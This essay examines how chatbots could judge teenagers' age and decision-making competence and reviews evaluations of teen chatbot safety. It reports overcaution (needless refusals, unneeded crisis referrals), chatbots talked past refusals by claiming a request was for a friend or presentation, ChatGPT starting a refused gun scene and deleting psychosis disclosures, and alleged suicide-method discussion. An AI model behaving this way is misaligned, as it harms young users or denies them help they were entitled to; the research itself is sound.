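Behavioural prediction is the easiest method to overlook, because the user does nothing. If the general topics of her conversations count as evidence, a 15-year-old's question about contraception may help to reveal her age. An adult who dislikes this can end the predictions by verifying her age, which requires showing Persona her face or passport. Persona deletes the image within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an estimated age. TechRadar reports that frustrated adults still see having to prove their age as an invasion of privacy.

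A date of birth could settle whether a user is 14 or 16, which the other signals do badly. But adults have the most reason to verify their age, so a company would know exact ages mainly for users the steps don't apply to.

All of these checks also fail if a teenager can go elsewhere. Koh (2026), in *Mandate age checks on AI chatbots to protect minors*, points out that people can start talking to Gemini without a Google account, whereas Anthropic requires every Claude user to register and analyses activity to find those under 18. She wants governments to require age checks, since users will otherwise move to the least restrictive chatbot. Zhang Renwen, a communication researcher she quotes, would make the youth filters the default for everyone. That would spare teenagers the age check, but adults who wanted the filters off would presumably still have to prove their age.

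### Four abilities and a scored interview

Knowing that a user is 15 does not settle whether she can make a particular decision. The usual method for assessing this in medicine goes back to *Assessing patients' capacities to consent to treatment* (Appelbaum and Grisso, 1988), which drew four abilities from the legal standards for competence. A patient must be able to communicate a choice, understand the relevant information, appreciate her own situation and its consequences, and reason with the information.

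*Assessment of Patients' Competence to Consent to Treatment* (Appelbaum, 2007) begins with a 75-year-old woman who has diabetes and a gangrenous foot ulcer. She refuses the amputation her surgeon recommends, saying that she has lived long enough and wants to die with her body intact. She has clearly expressed a choice, but assessing her competence also involves her understanding, appreciation and reasoning. To show understanding, she has to explain what the surgeon proposes and what will happen without it. Appreciation is harder to show, since a patient may say that gangrene kills and still believe that her own foot is only bruised. To show reasoning, she has to compare the options based on what she cares about, and her wish to keep her body intact could be a sound part of that comparison. Her doctor still has reason to investigate, because she has become confused over the past year and now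 seems depressed.

In the 1990s, Grisso, Appelbaum and a colleague developed the MacCAT-T, a structured interview that scores patients on the four abilities. The interviewer explains the patient's condition, the recommended treatment, its risks and benefits, and the alternatives, then asks about each. Answers get 2 points if they are adequate, 1 if partial and 0 if inadequate.

| Section | What the patient has to do | Range |
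|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Put the information into her own words | 0–6 |
| Appreciation | Accept that it applies to her and that treatment might help | 0–4 |
| Reasoning | Compare the options and name consequences, including some the interviewer did not mention | 0–8 |
| Expressing a choice | State a clear choice | 0–2 |

The ranges and tasks come from *Behavioral and Psychological Symptoms Impact Clinical Competence in Alzheimer’s Disease*, which used a Brazilian version. The manual sets no pass mark, and according to *Reliability of clinical judgment for evaluation of informed consent*, it has no total score that separates competent patients from the rest. So the clinician has to decide whether 4 out of 6 for understanding is enough for the proposed treatment.

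Clinicians who use a structured assessment tool agree closely on the scores. In *The Greek version of the MacArthur competence assessment tool for treatment*, three psychiatrists each rated 39 inpatients, and their agreement on the four sections ranged from 0.96 to 1, where 1 is perfect. Clinicians agree much less on whether someone is competent when they judge without such a tool. In a 1997 study by Daniel Marson and colleagues, five doctors who watched the same recorded interviews agreed almost every time about healthy older people, but only 56 per cent of the time about patients with mild Alzheimer's disease. Doctors evidently find it easy to recognise plainly competent people, but the teenagers a company would want to check are more likely to be borderline cases.

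Nobody has a better standard for competence than expert judgment. *Feasibility of an Assessment Tool for Children's Competence to Consent* describes a pilot of the MacCAT-T with children considering genetic tests, in which researchers counted a child as competent if two out of three experts thought so. Even a tool that matched this standard perfectly would sometimes disagree with one of the experts.

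### Language models as assessors

A few recent studies have tested whether language models can make such judgements, though mostly about adults and mostly from written summaries. In the largest, *Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment*, Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues (2026) wrote anonymous summaries of 234 adults whom Turkish courts had sent to a hospital for assessment, and asked three models which of five legal outcomes fitted each person. They compared the answers with the recommendations of a board of three specialists.

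The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, agreed with the board in 86.3 per cent of cases. After correcting for chance, the three models' agreement with the board ranged from 0.60 to 0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When retested about a month later, they gave the same answer at least 94 per cent of the time. But the board had recommended full guardianship for 65.8 per cent of the patients, so a program that always recommended it would have agreed with the board in about two cases out of three.

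The models did worst on a milder measure for people who ask for a guardian because of old age, disability or serious illness. They recognised only about 30 per cent of these cases and usually recommended full guardianship instead. This was partly because the summaries did not record whether the person had asked. Aydogan and colleagues also attribute the errors to the models giving too much weight to diagnoses and too little to the abilities people still had. A chatbot with the same tendency might focus on the word "anxiety" in a 16-year-old's message and ignore the rest.

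The summaries also made the task easier than it would be in a conversation. Specialists had already examined each patient, and the sample case includes a psychiatrist's finding of impaired insight and judgement. A chatbot would have to detect such impairment itself.

An earlier test gave worse results. In *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, Mugu, Carr and colleagues (2025) put 44 yes-or-no cases about patient autonomy to GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5. The models matched the majority of five doctors in only 22 to 27 cases. In one case, a teacher brings a nine-year-old to hospital with a broken elbow that needs surgery, but not urgently. Gemini answered that the surgeon could go ahead, overlooking the parents. When the researchers asked instead whether the surgeon had the necessary consent, it answered no. With improved prompts, the models matched the doctors in 38 to 40 cases,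 but the researchers tested the prompts on the same cases they had used to improve them, so the gain may not carry over to new ones.

Only one of these studies used anything resembling a conversation, and it tested recognition of psychiatric symptoms, not competence. In *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment*, ten models read transcripts of three simulated interviews, and 108 early-career clinicians watched the recordings. The best models were right on 72 per cent of items, outscoring about 64 per cent of the clinicians. Clinicians tended to see symptoms that were not there, while models more often marked an item as impossible to assess. In a competence check, the models' caution would help if it led to another question, but not if it led to a refusal.

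All these models are at least a generation behind the best ones of late 2026, which would probably score higher. Even a better model cannot see that a girl is crying or that someone is standing behind her. Nobody seems to have tested whether any model can judge if a teenager in a live conversation is competent to make a particular decision.

Chatbots do not usually check whether people understand them unless told to. *Evaluating the ability of AI chatbots to provide informed consent information* examined several chatbots' answers about common cancer operations, and only one answer, from ChatGPT, included any attempt to check the reader's understanding. A company could change that with a few lines of instructions.

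### A Gillick test with four questions

The closest thing to a trial of an online check with teenagers comes from the University of Bath. In *Consenting for themselves*, Loades, Willis and colleagues (2025) wanted to let under-16s join anonymous, low-risk mental health studies without asking their parents. They wrote four multiple-choice questions about a real study of a short online exercise in being kinder to oneself. The questions covered the study's purpose, what the participant would have to do, the possible benefits and the risks. Each had four possible answers, one of them correct.

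Fifteen teenagers aged 13 to 15 read the information sheet, answered the questions, and then explained the study to an interviewer in their own words.

| | Could explain all four points | Could not explain at least one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four answers correct | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| At least one wrong | 0 | 8 | 8 |

Loades and colleagues emphasise that the answers and the explanations matched for 11 of the 15, but eight of those 11 teenagers failed both. Of the seven who passed the quiz, only three could explain everything it was supposed to test. Some of the others had confused the study in the questions with the interview study they were in, and the match improved when the interviewers explained the difference better. With so few people, the true figure could be very different. Still, the result suggests that choosing the right sentence from a list is easier than producing one.

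A teenager is unlikely to pass by guessing. If she picked answers at random, she would have a one in 256 chance of getting all four questions right. If she could rule out two answers to each question, such as the claim that a self-kindness exercise teaches you to pass exams, her chance would rise to one in 16, or 12 per cent over two attempts. Loades and colleagues recommend a second attempt because a wrong answer may come from poor concentration or from skipping through the information sheet, though they note that further retakes make a lucky guess more likely. *Missing assent*, a review of HIV research with young people, lists an online study of 14-to-17-year-olds that allowed three attempts.

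Most of the teenagers and parents liked the idea. One father preferred it to "flicking the switch at 16", and several people thought that answering the questions helped teenagers understand the study. Others found it stressful. Max was scared of getting the answers wrong, and Anna found that she had taken in less than she thought. Parents worried about children who read poorly, and they disagreed about which subjects would be suitable. Every teenager in the sample had a parent's permission to be interviewed, so the trial left out the teenagers the method is meant for, those who could not or would not ask for permission.

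Four months after the paper appeared, the Court of Appeal ruled on the limits of Gillick. The ruling casts doubt on using such a test for research consent, but it does not affect the trial's findings on measuring understanding.

### What a chatbot could ask the 15-year-old

Suppose the girl who needs emergency contraception writes at eleven on a Saturday night. The chatbot should first tell her that the pills work better the sooner she takes them, with a limit of three or five days depending on the type, and that a pharmacist or clinic can help. It could then ask four questions, one for each ability.

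| Ability | Question | A good enough answer |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Can you tell me in your own words what the pill does, and why the timing matters? | It makes pregnancy less likely, it works better early, and it can fail |
| Appreciation | What could happen in your case if you didn't take anything? | She could get pregnant, even from having sex once |
| Reasoning | What are your options now, and which seems best to you? | She compares at least two, such as a late pharmacy tonight and a clinic on Monday, and gives a reason |
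| Expressing a choice | So what have you decided to do? | A clear plan that she does not reverse five minutes later |

Fixed questions of this kind have a precedent. *Designing Consent Processes for Research With Older Adults* describes assessing people through conversation, and advises researchers to decide on the important points and the questions beforehand so that different interviewers make similar judgments.

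A careful chatbot would also ask two questions unrelated to competence. It would ask whether there is an adult she trusts who could help, following Lord Fraser's condition about parents, and whether she wanted to have sex, to check for abuse.

Under the threshold *p* > *H*/(*B* + *H*), the basic facts and the pharmacy's address require no minimum competence, because they would help her even if she understood little else. The chatbot therefore gives them before it asks its questions. Her answers are more useful for finding out what to explain again than for deciding what to tell her. If she thought the pill would also protect her next weekend, the chatbot could correct her before she acted on that belief.

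The same questions would matter more in the case of the 14-year-old's diet. She might describe the dangers of starvation accurately but add that she would stop in time, which is a failure of appreciation. But an interview modelled on the MacCAT-T could still miss priorities that an eating disorder had distorted. *Assisted dying requests from people in detention* criticises the tool for measuring all four abilities mainly as intellectual ones and leaving out emotion.

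### Coached answers and false claims

A teenager who wants an answer can learn what to say. In the case of the pill, the chatbot has just told her what to say. She could also ask a different chatbot, or the same one in a new chat, to write four sensible replies. If many teenagers faced the same questions, the answers would be on social media within days. Changing the questions would help against memorised replies, but not against replies that a chatbot writes for her.

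Some of this coaching is harmless, because a girl who looks up the pill's effects to pass the assessment still learns them. Coaching is more dangerous when the assessment tests appreciation, because a teenager can accurately report a drug's risks but lie about whether she thinks they apply to her.

A 14-year-old can also lie and say that she is 19, that she is a nurse, or that she is asking for her sister. Patients lie to doctors too, as Lord Templeman complained, but doctors can at least see them. The Bath researchers, who offered teenagers a £10 voucher for an interview, had to filter out what seemed to be bots and fraudulent applicants. A determined teenager might value a forbidden answer as much as that voucher.

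### Fluency and fairness

A check carried out through conversation favours people who are good with words. *Standardization of criteria in MacCAT‐T and MacCAT‐CR for monoclonal anti–beta‐amyloid antibodies*, a study of how to assess patients for new Alzheimer's drugs, notes that the MacCAT-T depends strongly on verbal ability, especially recall. A patient may understand an explanation but be unable to repeat it.

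One girl might answer the question about timing by writing that emergency contraception is time-sensitive and that its efficacy declines with delay. Another might write, "u gotta take it asap or it might not work." They have said the same thing, but a model that associates polished writing with maturity could score the first girl higher. It could also pass someone who pasted in a fluent paragraph she didn't understand.

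A 16-year-old who immigrated last year, or a boy with dyslexia, may understand more than their writing suggests. An autistic girl may take a vague question about what "could happen" so literally that her answer looks confused. Cleo, a parent in the Bath study, wanted to be sure that a child's apparent lack of understanding was not really trouble with the language.

Appelbaum and Grisso wrote that patients must have the chance to show their highest level of mental functioning, so a chatbot should let a user answer in her own language, speak instead of typing, and scroll back to the explanation. The MacCAT-CR, the version for research, already gives people cards with the information on them, so the interview depends less on memory. The chatbot could also accept a partial answer and ask about the missing part. These remedies are simple, although each also makes coaching a little easier.

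### Who seems mature

American research has found that adults tend to see Black girls as older, less innocent and more sexually experienced than white girls of the same age, a pattern known as adultification. A model trained on what people write could easily learn this pattern.

Castleman and Korolova (2025), in *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models*, tested several Llama and GPT models for this bias. They asked each model many times to rate girls of different races from 1 to 5 on traits such as "mature", "defiant" and "does not need protection". Llama-3.1-70B gave Black girls an average of 4.83 and white girls 3.10. Every model rated Black girls higher except GPT-4o, which rated white girls higher, possibly because of overcorrection. Most of the models also rated Black girls higher on pleasant traits such as "kind", so part of the gap is a general tendency to rate them higher.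 But the gap was wider for the traits linked to adultification, at 0.62 points compared with 0.43 for the pleasant traits.

Few users would ask a model outright for its opinion of a race, so Castleman and Korolova also had the larger models write profiles of two girls and then decide, for example, which should get the harsher punishment at school or which was sexually active. The models chose the Black girl more often than the white girl. GPT-4o's good behaviour on the direct question is therefore little reassurance about its judgement of a story.

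A chatbot that assessed competence would seldom be told a user's race, but it might infer it from her name, dialect or neighbourhood. If it judged a Black 14-year-old to be more mature than she was, it would give her franker answers and less protection, and it might be slower to detect that an older man was exploiting her. The opposite bias could lead it to refuse a competent teenager an answer because she seemed young. Castleman and Korolova ran their experiments between November 2024 and April 2025, on models that are now old, and they did not test judgements of competence. A company could test those judgements for bias quite cheaply by having its model score the same answers under different names and in different dialects, then comparing the scores.

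Clinicians may well have the same biases, although each clinician's reach fewer teenagers.

### The same pass, two meanings

Even an unbiased check that nobody cheated could mislead, because the chance that a user who passes is competent depends on how common competence is among those making the request. Suppose a check is right 85 per cent of the time, both for users who are competent to make a decision and for those who are not, and 1,000 teenagers take it for each of two requests. Sixty per cent of those making the first request are competent, perhaps because it is a question about contraception that mostly older teenagers ask, but only 20 per cent of those making the second, which might be for a crash diet, are competent.

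| For every 1,000 users (illustrative) | 60% competent | 20% competent |
|---|---|---|
| Competent and pass | 510 | 170 |
| Not competent but pass | 60 | 120 |
| Chance that a user who passes is competent | 89% | 59% |
| Competent but fail | 90 | 30 |

The check is equally accurate in both columns, but a pass is less reliable in the second because many more users could pass by mistake. If the harm is four times the benefit, the threshold is 80 per cent. A pass meets that threshold for the first request but not for the second, where the check would have to be right about 94 per cent of the time.

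Coaching would make a pass much weaker evidence of competence. If half of the users who are not competent and would have failed learned how to pass, a user who passed would have a 69 per cent chance of being competent for the first request and a 27 per cent chance for the second.

A company could ask users to pass two checks. If the checks made their mistakes independently, a user who passed both for the second request would have an 89 per cent chance of being competent, although more than a quarter of competent users would fail at least one. But two checks by the same model would not be independent, since a girl who wrongly passed the first because she answered fluently would probably pass the second too. A check by a different kind of assessor, such as a nurse, would add more information than a second check by the model.

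The company would also have to know whether the 60 per cent or the 20 per cent column applied, and nobody has measured this for any sensitive request. It could pay clinicians to interview a sample of teenagers who had asked about the same thing. But the teenagers would need parental permission to take part, as those in the Bath study did, so the sample would not include the 15-year-old who wrote on Saturday night.

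## What answering, refusing and telling parents each cost

Even if a company could recognise every competent teenager, it would still need to know how much harm a bad answer does and how much good a useful one does to calculate the threshold *H*/(*B* + *H*). A chatbot can hurt a teenager by giving a bad answer or withholding a good one, and the company can hurt her by telling her parents something she needed to keep private.

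Bad answers have been measured better than the effects of refusing or telling parents, because anyone can pose as a teenager and count them. Studies of doctors and clinics give a fair idea of how teenagers react when their parents might find out. Hardly anyone has measured what happens to teenagers after a chatbot refuses to answer them.

### ChatGPT for Teens before and after its launch

The largest independent test is *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), by the Youth AI Safety Institute, which is part of Common Sense Media. Testers ran prompts on teen accounts in July and early August 2026, then repeated them on the same kinds of accounts after OpenAI launched the teen version on 18 August. They ran more than 4,000 prompts in total, about half before the launch and half after, and rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18.

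Much of the testing concerned mental health. Three psychiatrists read 390 prompts and decided that 201 called for a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a particular kind of professional or a general medical service. Testers then sent the prompts from parent-linked accounts that gave the user's age as 13.

| Share of replies to the 201 prompts that did this | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
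| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific professional | 68% | 58% |
| Pointed to a general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Gave at least one of these three | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language | 88% | 78% |

After the launch, ChatGPT gave no crisis resource in about a quarter of the cases that needed one. The drop from 77 to 74 per cent amounts to about six prompts and could easily be chance. Chance is less likely to explain the fall in mentions of hotlines or the rise in mentions of trusted adults, but the teen version may not be the cause either. The Institute acknowledges that OpenAI could have changed the underlying model between July and late September.

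The averages combine topics with very different results. ChatGPT named a hotline in 63 per cent of replies about depression before the launch and 3 per cent after it. For suicide and self-harm, the figure fell from 88 to 77 per cent, while for drugs and alcohol it rose from 4 to 58 per cent.

Missed referrals include replies that were not dangerous, such as one that urged a girl to tell her mother but named no doctor or hotline. The clinicians who reviewed the replies thought much of the content was sound. ChatGPT refused to give a 13-year-old a minimum number of calories, would not help her hide signs of an eating disorder from her mother, and recognised symptoms that needed a doctor. It also refused every request for romantic or sexual roleplay, although it sometimes played along when a tester started talking to it as a partner. Its advice on friendships, family conflict, coming out and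 puberty was generally suitable. On this evidence, ChatGPT would probably not give the 14-year-old dieter her meal plan.

Other protections failed. ChatGPT declined to act out a scene with a gun and then started the scene in the next sentence. When a tester described symptoms of psychosis and then claimed to be joking, ChatGPT agreed to remove the disclosures from its memory. The new homework reminder had little effect. With Study Mode off, ChatGPT completed all 80 test assignments, up from about 80 per cent of assignments before the launch.

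Before the launch, nearly every reply to the 201 prompts contained a question, often a check on whether the user was in immediate danger. Afterwards only 13 per cent did. A chatbot that asks so few questions cannot learn much about a user, let alone assess her competence. The testers also found no differences in language, complexity or content between replies to accounts for 13-year-olds and accounts for 17-year-olds. In practice, as in OpenAI's written rules, 13 to 17 is a single age band. Replies to the same prompts also became harder to read after the launch, rising from about an eighth-grade to a tenth-grade level, which is a bigger problem at 13 than at 17.

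### Missed ages and missed alerts

Testers also registered several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds, then posed as young teenagers. Over seven days they sent roughly 1,000 prompts about puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the stated age in its replies, but OpenAI never moved the accounts to the teen version. This is surprising because OpenAI says it applies teen protections when it has too little information to be sure of a user's age. The test was small and does not show how often the system misses real teenagers.

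To test parental alerts, the Institute linked more than a dozen new accounts to parent accounts. Testers posed as four invented teenagers who were explicit about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, in conversations lasting from five minutes to an hour. No parent account received an alert. The mental-health tests that ran for weeks produced four alerts. Two came before the launch, one three hours after the first crisis-level message and the other three days after. The two after the launch came within an hour of testing on those topics, but neither included the time of the conversation.

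The testers concluded that alerts depend on an account's history, not on how serious a message is. OpenAI's explanation is that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. In ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), the company says most of the testing may have ended before the controls were active. The Institute replies that some of the accounts had been linked for longer, but gives no number.

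The tests cannot settle this disagreement, because the accounts that produced alerts had both a long history and a long-standing link. The eating-disorder results are also hard to interpret, because OpenAI did not switch on those alerts until 10 September, two weeks into the second round. Under either explanation, a parent who links the accounts because she is worried about that same night might not get an alert.

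ABC News reports that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other technology companies. The Youth AI Safety Institute states that its funders include makers of products it evaluates and that it has full editorial independence. OpenAI checked a draft for factual errors but had no say over the findings. ChatGPT received the lowest rating available, whereas a funder's influence would be expected to soften a rating. The rating is also low partly because of how the scale works. The Institute expects a referral in at least 95 per cent of the cases that need one. ChatGPT fell short on three of five severe harms, and failing on any one of them is enough for the worst safety rating.

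### OpenAI's own results

OpenAI tests how its models treat users under 18 and publishes the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers six areas: sexual content, emotional reliance, eating disorders, self-harm, gore, and age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. Astra did better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in all six and improved most on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous activities.

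These results and the Institute's could both be right. OpenAI scores whether a model keeps to its rules for teenagers, while the Institute mainly measured whether ChatGPT sent a teenager to someone who could help. If ChatGPT refused to write a crash diet but didn't mention a doctor, it could pass OpenAI's test and fail the Institute's.

The prompts also differ. The Institute wrote its own, while OpenAI draws on some of the hardest examples from real use and warns that its scores do not show how often failures occur in ordinary conversations. OpenAI tested with the teen protections already on, while the Institute tested the whole product, including whether the protections came on at all. A model can therefore get better at answering teenagers while the product still treats a 13-year-old as a 19-year-old.

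OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely than earlier models to refuse harmless requests, but that result is for users in general. The under-18 tests check only whether the model stays within its limits, so a model that became needlessly strict with teenagers could still improve its scores.

### What other tests count as a failure

Florence Sheen, a researcher at the University of Leicester, had fictional adolescents ask a range of chatbots about eating, weight and appearance. Gilmour and Toseeb report that some replies were supportive and encouraged the user to talk to a trusted adult, while others were subtly harmful. One persona asked about popular diets and got a list of commercial ones with no warning, and some replies presented a tip for suppressing hunger as health advice. Good and bad advice often appeared in the same conversation, so a single verdict of safe or unsafe would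 miss much of this variation. Sheen also worries that a perfectionist teenager might follow a list exactly and ignore the caveats. For the 14-year-old dieter, a partial answer with a warning could therefore have much the same effect as a full answer.

In 2025, before OpenAI had a teen version of ChatGPT, the Center for Countering Digital Hate published *Fake friend*. Its researchers wrote 60 prompts for three invented 13-year-olds and sent each prompt 20 times through ChatGPT's developer interface. They judged 638 of the 1,200 replies (53 per cent) harmful. *Fake friend* also describes separate conversations in which testers got past refusals by saying that the request was for a presentation or a friend. Refusals that are this easy to get past mainly stop teenagers who are honest about why they are asking.

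Researchers have also built benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts that anyone can run on a new model. *MinorBench* (2025) covers risky content for children in general. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests 13 models on scenarios from Chinese teenagers' lives. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) deals with children aged 7 to 11, younger than the teenagers discussed here. *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages* (Murali, Afroogh and colleagues, 2025) uses simulated children in four age groups, including 12 to 14 and 15 to 17.

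| Benchmark | What counts against a model | How it scores a bare refusal |
|---|---|---|
| *MinorBench* | Answering any of 299 prompts about sex, drugs, self-harm and similar subjects | As a success |
| Wang and colleagues | Making a risky plan easier to carry out | 0 on a scale from −2 to +2 |
| Arif and colleagues | Unsafe content, but also a poor fit for the child's age, lack of support or weak boundaries | As a failure if it offers no guidance |
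| Murali and colleagues | Low marks on nine aspects of safety, weighted differently at each age | By its effect on those marks |

A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on *MinorBench*. GPT-4o-mini refused 4.3 per cent of the prompts under one set of standing instructions and 97 per cent under another. These figures don't measure how many harmless questions it would have refused under the second set.

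Wang and colleagues use a better scale, because its top mark requires a specific alternative that the teenager could act on. Every model they tested scored below zero on more than half of the prompts about meeting online contacts or other risky company offline. But every item in their set involves a risk, and they don't cover needless refusals of harmless questions.

Arif and colleagues come closest to measuring the harm done by refusal. When nothing in a prompt showed that a child was asking, models refused without offering guidance in 25.1 per cent of replies overall and 83.8 per cent of replies about self-harm. Models might do better with teenagers, but the study shows that researchers can score an unhelpful refusal as an error.

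The benchmark from Murali and colleagues is unusual because its standard changes with the user's age. Its first filter treats "meet up" as high-risk in a reply to a 6-year-old but neutral in a reply to a 16-year-old. However, language models simulate the users, so the results are weak evidence of how real teenagers would fare.

Most of these tests examine what a model writes more than the state of the person it is writing to. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026) sorts the categories in existing safety schemes by whether they concern the model's output or the user. Sexual content and profanity in *MinorBench* concern the output, for example, while emotional dependency in another benchmark concerns the user. A chatbot could pass every test of its output and still fail to notice that a girl was in trouble. Common Sense Media (2025) found that chatbots overlooked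 signs of trouble on every platform it tested, and called these signs "missed breadcrumbs".

In the most serious claim about a chatbot's answers, which is still in litigation, Adam Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with him and discouraged him from confiding in his mother. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Both descriptions could be accurate, given how often Sheen found good and bad advice side by side. One case cannot show how often such harm occurs, whatever a court decides.

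None of the tests can show that either, because no real teenager acted on the replies. To estimate *H*, a company would need to know how many teenagers who get a bad answer follow it, and what happens to them. Younger teenagers may be more likely to follow it. PBS mentions earlier Common Sense research in which 13- and 14-year-olds were significantly more likely than older teenagers to trust a chatbot's advice.

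### What happens when a teenager gets no answer

No study seems to have followed teenagers after a chatbot refused them. The best evidence comes from older ways of keeping information from young people.

In 2002 Caroline Richardson and colleagues tested how well software used in American schools and libraries blocked pornography, and how often it also blocked health sites. The strictest settings blocked 91 per cent of pornographic sites, compared with 87 per cent at the loosest settings, but they also blocked 24 per cent of health sites, compared with 1.4 per cent. These figures do not apply to chatbots, which are far better than those filters at understanding a question. But a company could easily use the same method, testing each version of its rules on matched sets of harmful and harmless questions from teenagers.

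Pharmacies have refused teenagers too. In a 2012 study, Tracey Wilkinson and colleagues had callers ask 943 pharmacies in five American cities about emergency contraception, which 17-year-olds could then buy without a prescription. Pharmacy staff told 19 per cent of the callers who posed as 17-year-olds that they could not get it at all, compared with 3 per cent of those who posed as doctors calling for a patient of that age. Because the callers were researchers, the study could not measure what a teenager would do after being refused.

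How much a refusal harms her depends on how long it delays her. In a World Health Organization trial that Gilda Piaggio and colleagues analysed in 1999, 0.5 per cent of women who took emergency contraception within 12 hours of sex became pregnant, compared with 1.8 per cent of those who took it between 25 and 36 hours after. By those figures, a day's delay for 1,000 girls would lead to about 13 more pregnancies. A later analysis of four trials found no clear decline in the effect of the most common pill until the fifth day, which would mean that a day's delay leads to almost no extra pregnancies. Nobody knows how many girls a refusal would delay. One might lose two minutes by turning to a search engine, while another might conclude that no help was available and do nothing.

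Teenagers do seem to take emergency contraception sooner when it is easier to get. In 2004 Melanie Gold and colleagues reported on 301 young women aged 15 to 20, some of whom had received the pills in advance. Women in that group who used the pills took them about 11 hours after sex, compared with 22 hours in the other group. The advance group did not have more unprotected sex. The trial gave out pills and not just information, so its results probably overstate what a chatbot's answer could do.

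Research on sex education looks at the effects of giving teenagers information, though over months of lessons. In data from a national survey of American teenagers, Pamela Kohler and colleagues (2008) found that those taught about contraception as well as abstinence had less than half the odds of being involved in a pregnancy, compared with those who had no sex education. Schools that teach contraception may differ in other ways, so the lessons may explain only part of the difference. A study for the US government, published in 2007, avoided that problem by randomly assigning more than 2,000 young people to abstinence programmes or to whatever their area usually offered. Several years later, about half of each group had never had sex. Neither study gives much support to the fear that telling teenagers about contraception leads them to have sex.

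The evidence is more mixed for the 17-year-old's short story. Madelyn Gould and colleagues (2005) randomly assigned more than 2,300 American high-school students to a survey that asked about suicidal thoughts or one that did not. Two days later, the students who had been asked were no more distressed or suicidal than those who had not. This supports having a chatbot ask a young writer how she is.

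Fiction itself may carry some risk. Jeff Bridge and colleagues estimated that suicides among Americans aged 10 to 17 were 29 per cent higher than expected in the month after Netflix released *13 Reasons Why*, a series about a girl's suicide. Daniel Romer reanalysed the data and found that the rise among boys had begun the month before the release. Watching a graphic scene is also very different from writing a story with help, which nobody seems to have studied.

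Figures on how often current chatbots are needlessly cautious with teenagers are nearly as scarce. *CR4T* counted refusals by an old, small model. The Institute found that ChatGPT gave a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, although the Institute's experts thought none needed one. The testers worry that a teenager who constantly sees such referrals will stop reading them before one matters. Still, an unneeded referral does her much less harm than getting no answer.

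A company could learn more from its own records by counting how often teenagers who are refused rephrase the question, change the subject or leave, and by checking whether the pattern differs when the refusal names a pharmacy or a clinic. The records would not show what teenagers did after closing the app, so researchers would still have to ask some of them.

### What teenagers do when parents might find out

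The judge in the Axon case accepted that some young people would avoid doctors who might tell their parents, but he did not say how many. American researchers had already tried to measure the effect.

Carol Ford and colleagues (1997) played recordings of a doctor's appointment to 562 high-school students in California. When the doctor did not mention confidentiality, 53 per cent said they would go back. This rose to 62 per cent when he promised confidentiality but explained the exceptions, and to 72 per cent when he promised it without exceptions. Being honest about the exceptions therefore lowered the share by ten percentage points, but it was still higher than when he did not mention confidentiality. Promises of either kind also raised the share who would tell the doctor about sex, drugs or their mental health, from 39 to 47 per cent.

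Diane Reddy and colleagues (2002) surveyed 950 girls under 18 at family planning clinics in Wisconsin. Fifty-nine per cent said they would stop using the clinics' sexual health services, or delay or give up some of them, if the clinics had to tell their parents about prescribed contraceptives. Nearly all of those girls expected to continue having sex.

Both studies recorded what teenagers said they would do, which may overstate how many would actually do it. The Wisconsin girls had also chosen a confidential clinic, so they probably cared about privacy more than most. Rachel Jones and colleagues repeated the question in 2005 with about 1,500 girls at clinics across the United States. If the clinic had to notify parents, 79 per cent of the girls whose parents already knew about their visits said they would still come for contraception, compared with only 30 per cent of those whose parents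 did not know. A rule about telling parents mainly deters girls who are keeping something from them, including the 15-year-old who wants emergency contraception.

There is a little evidence about actual behaviour. In 1998 a county in Illinois began to require parents' consent before its health clinic gave contraceptives to minors. Madeline Zavodny (2004) found that births to women under 19 then rose as a share of all births, compared with nearby counties. One county is a small sample, and requiring consent is stricter than notifying parents, but the result is consistent with the surveys.

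### Alerts when a life is at risk

These studies all concern routine care. An alert about suicide is different because the teenager could die. Jason Jones and colleagues (2019) compared the answers of about 5,000 American adolescents with those of their parents, and found that half the parents of those who had thought of killing themselves were unaware of it. A parent who knows can stay with the teenager, remove dangerous items from the house and take her to a doctor. On a ConnectSafely page, OpenAI likewise says that alerts help families intervene early.

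Alerts to parents have to arrive very early. In 2001, Thomas Simon and colleagues interviewed 153 people aged 13 to 34 who had survived nearly lethal suicide attempts. About a quarter said they had acted less than five minutes after deciding to. OpenAI aims to send its alerts within an hour, which would be too late for them but could still help someone who had been struggling for days. An alert that arrives three days later, as one did in the Institute's tests, may not help at all.

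AI services differ in whom they inform and how fast. The Institute reports that in its tests of mental health apps designed for teenagers, explicit disclosures led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. In early 2026 Meta announced alerts for parents whose children repeatedly search Instagram for terms about suicide or self-harm, and said that similar alerts for its AI would follow. In 2025 Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, introduced a weekly email to parents listing which characters their child had chatted with and for how long, but not what they had discussed. It has since closed open-ended chats to users under 18.

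Claude, which Anthropic restricts to adults, offers help directly to the user. Common Sense Media's *Claude* reports that the app shows a panel from which someone in crisis can call or text a hotline without leaving the app. This protects her privacy, but she has to contact the hotline herself. The testers also found that the caution Claude showed after a disclosure often disappeared when the user started a new chat.

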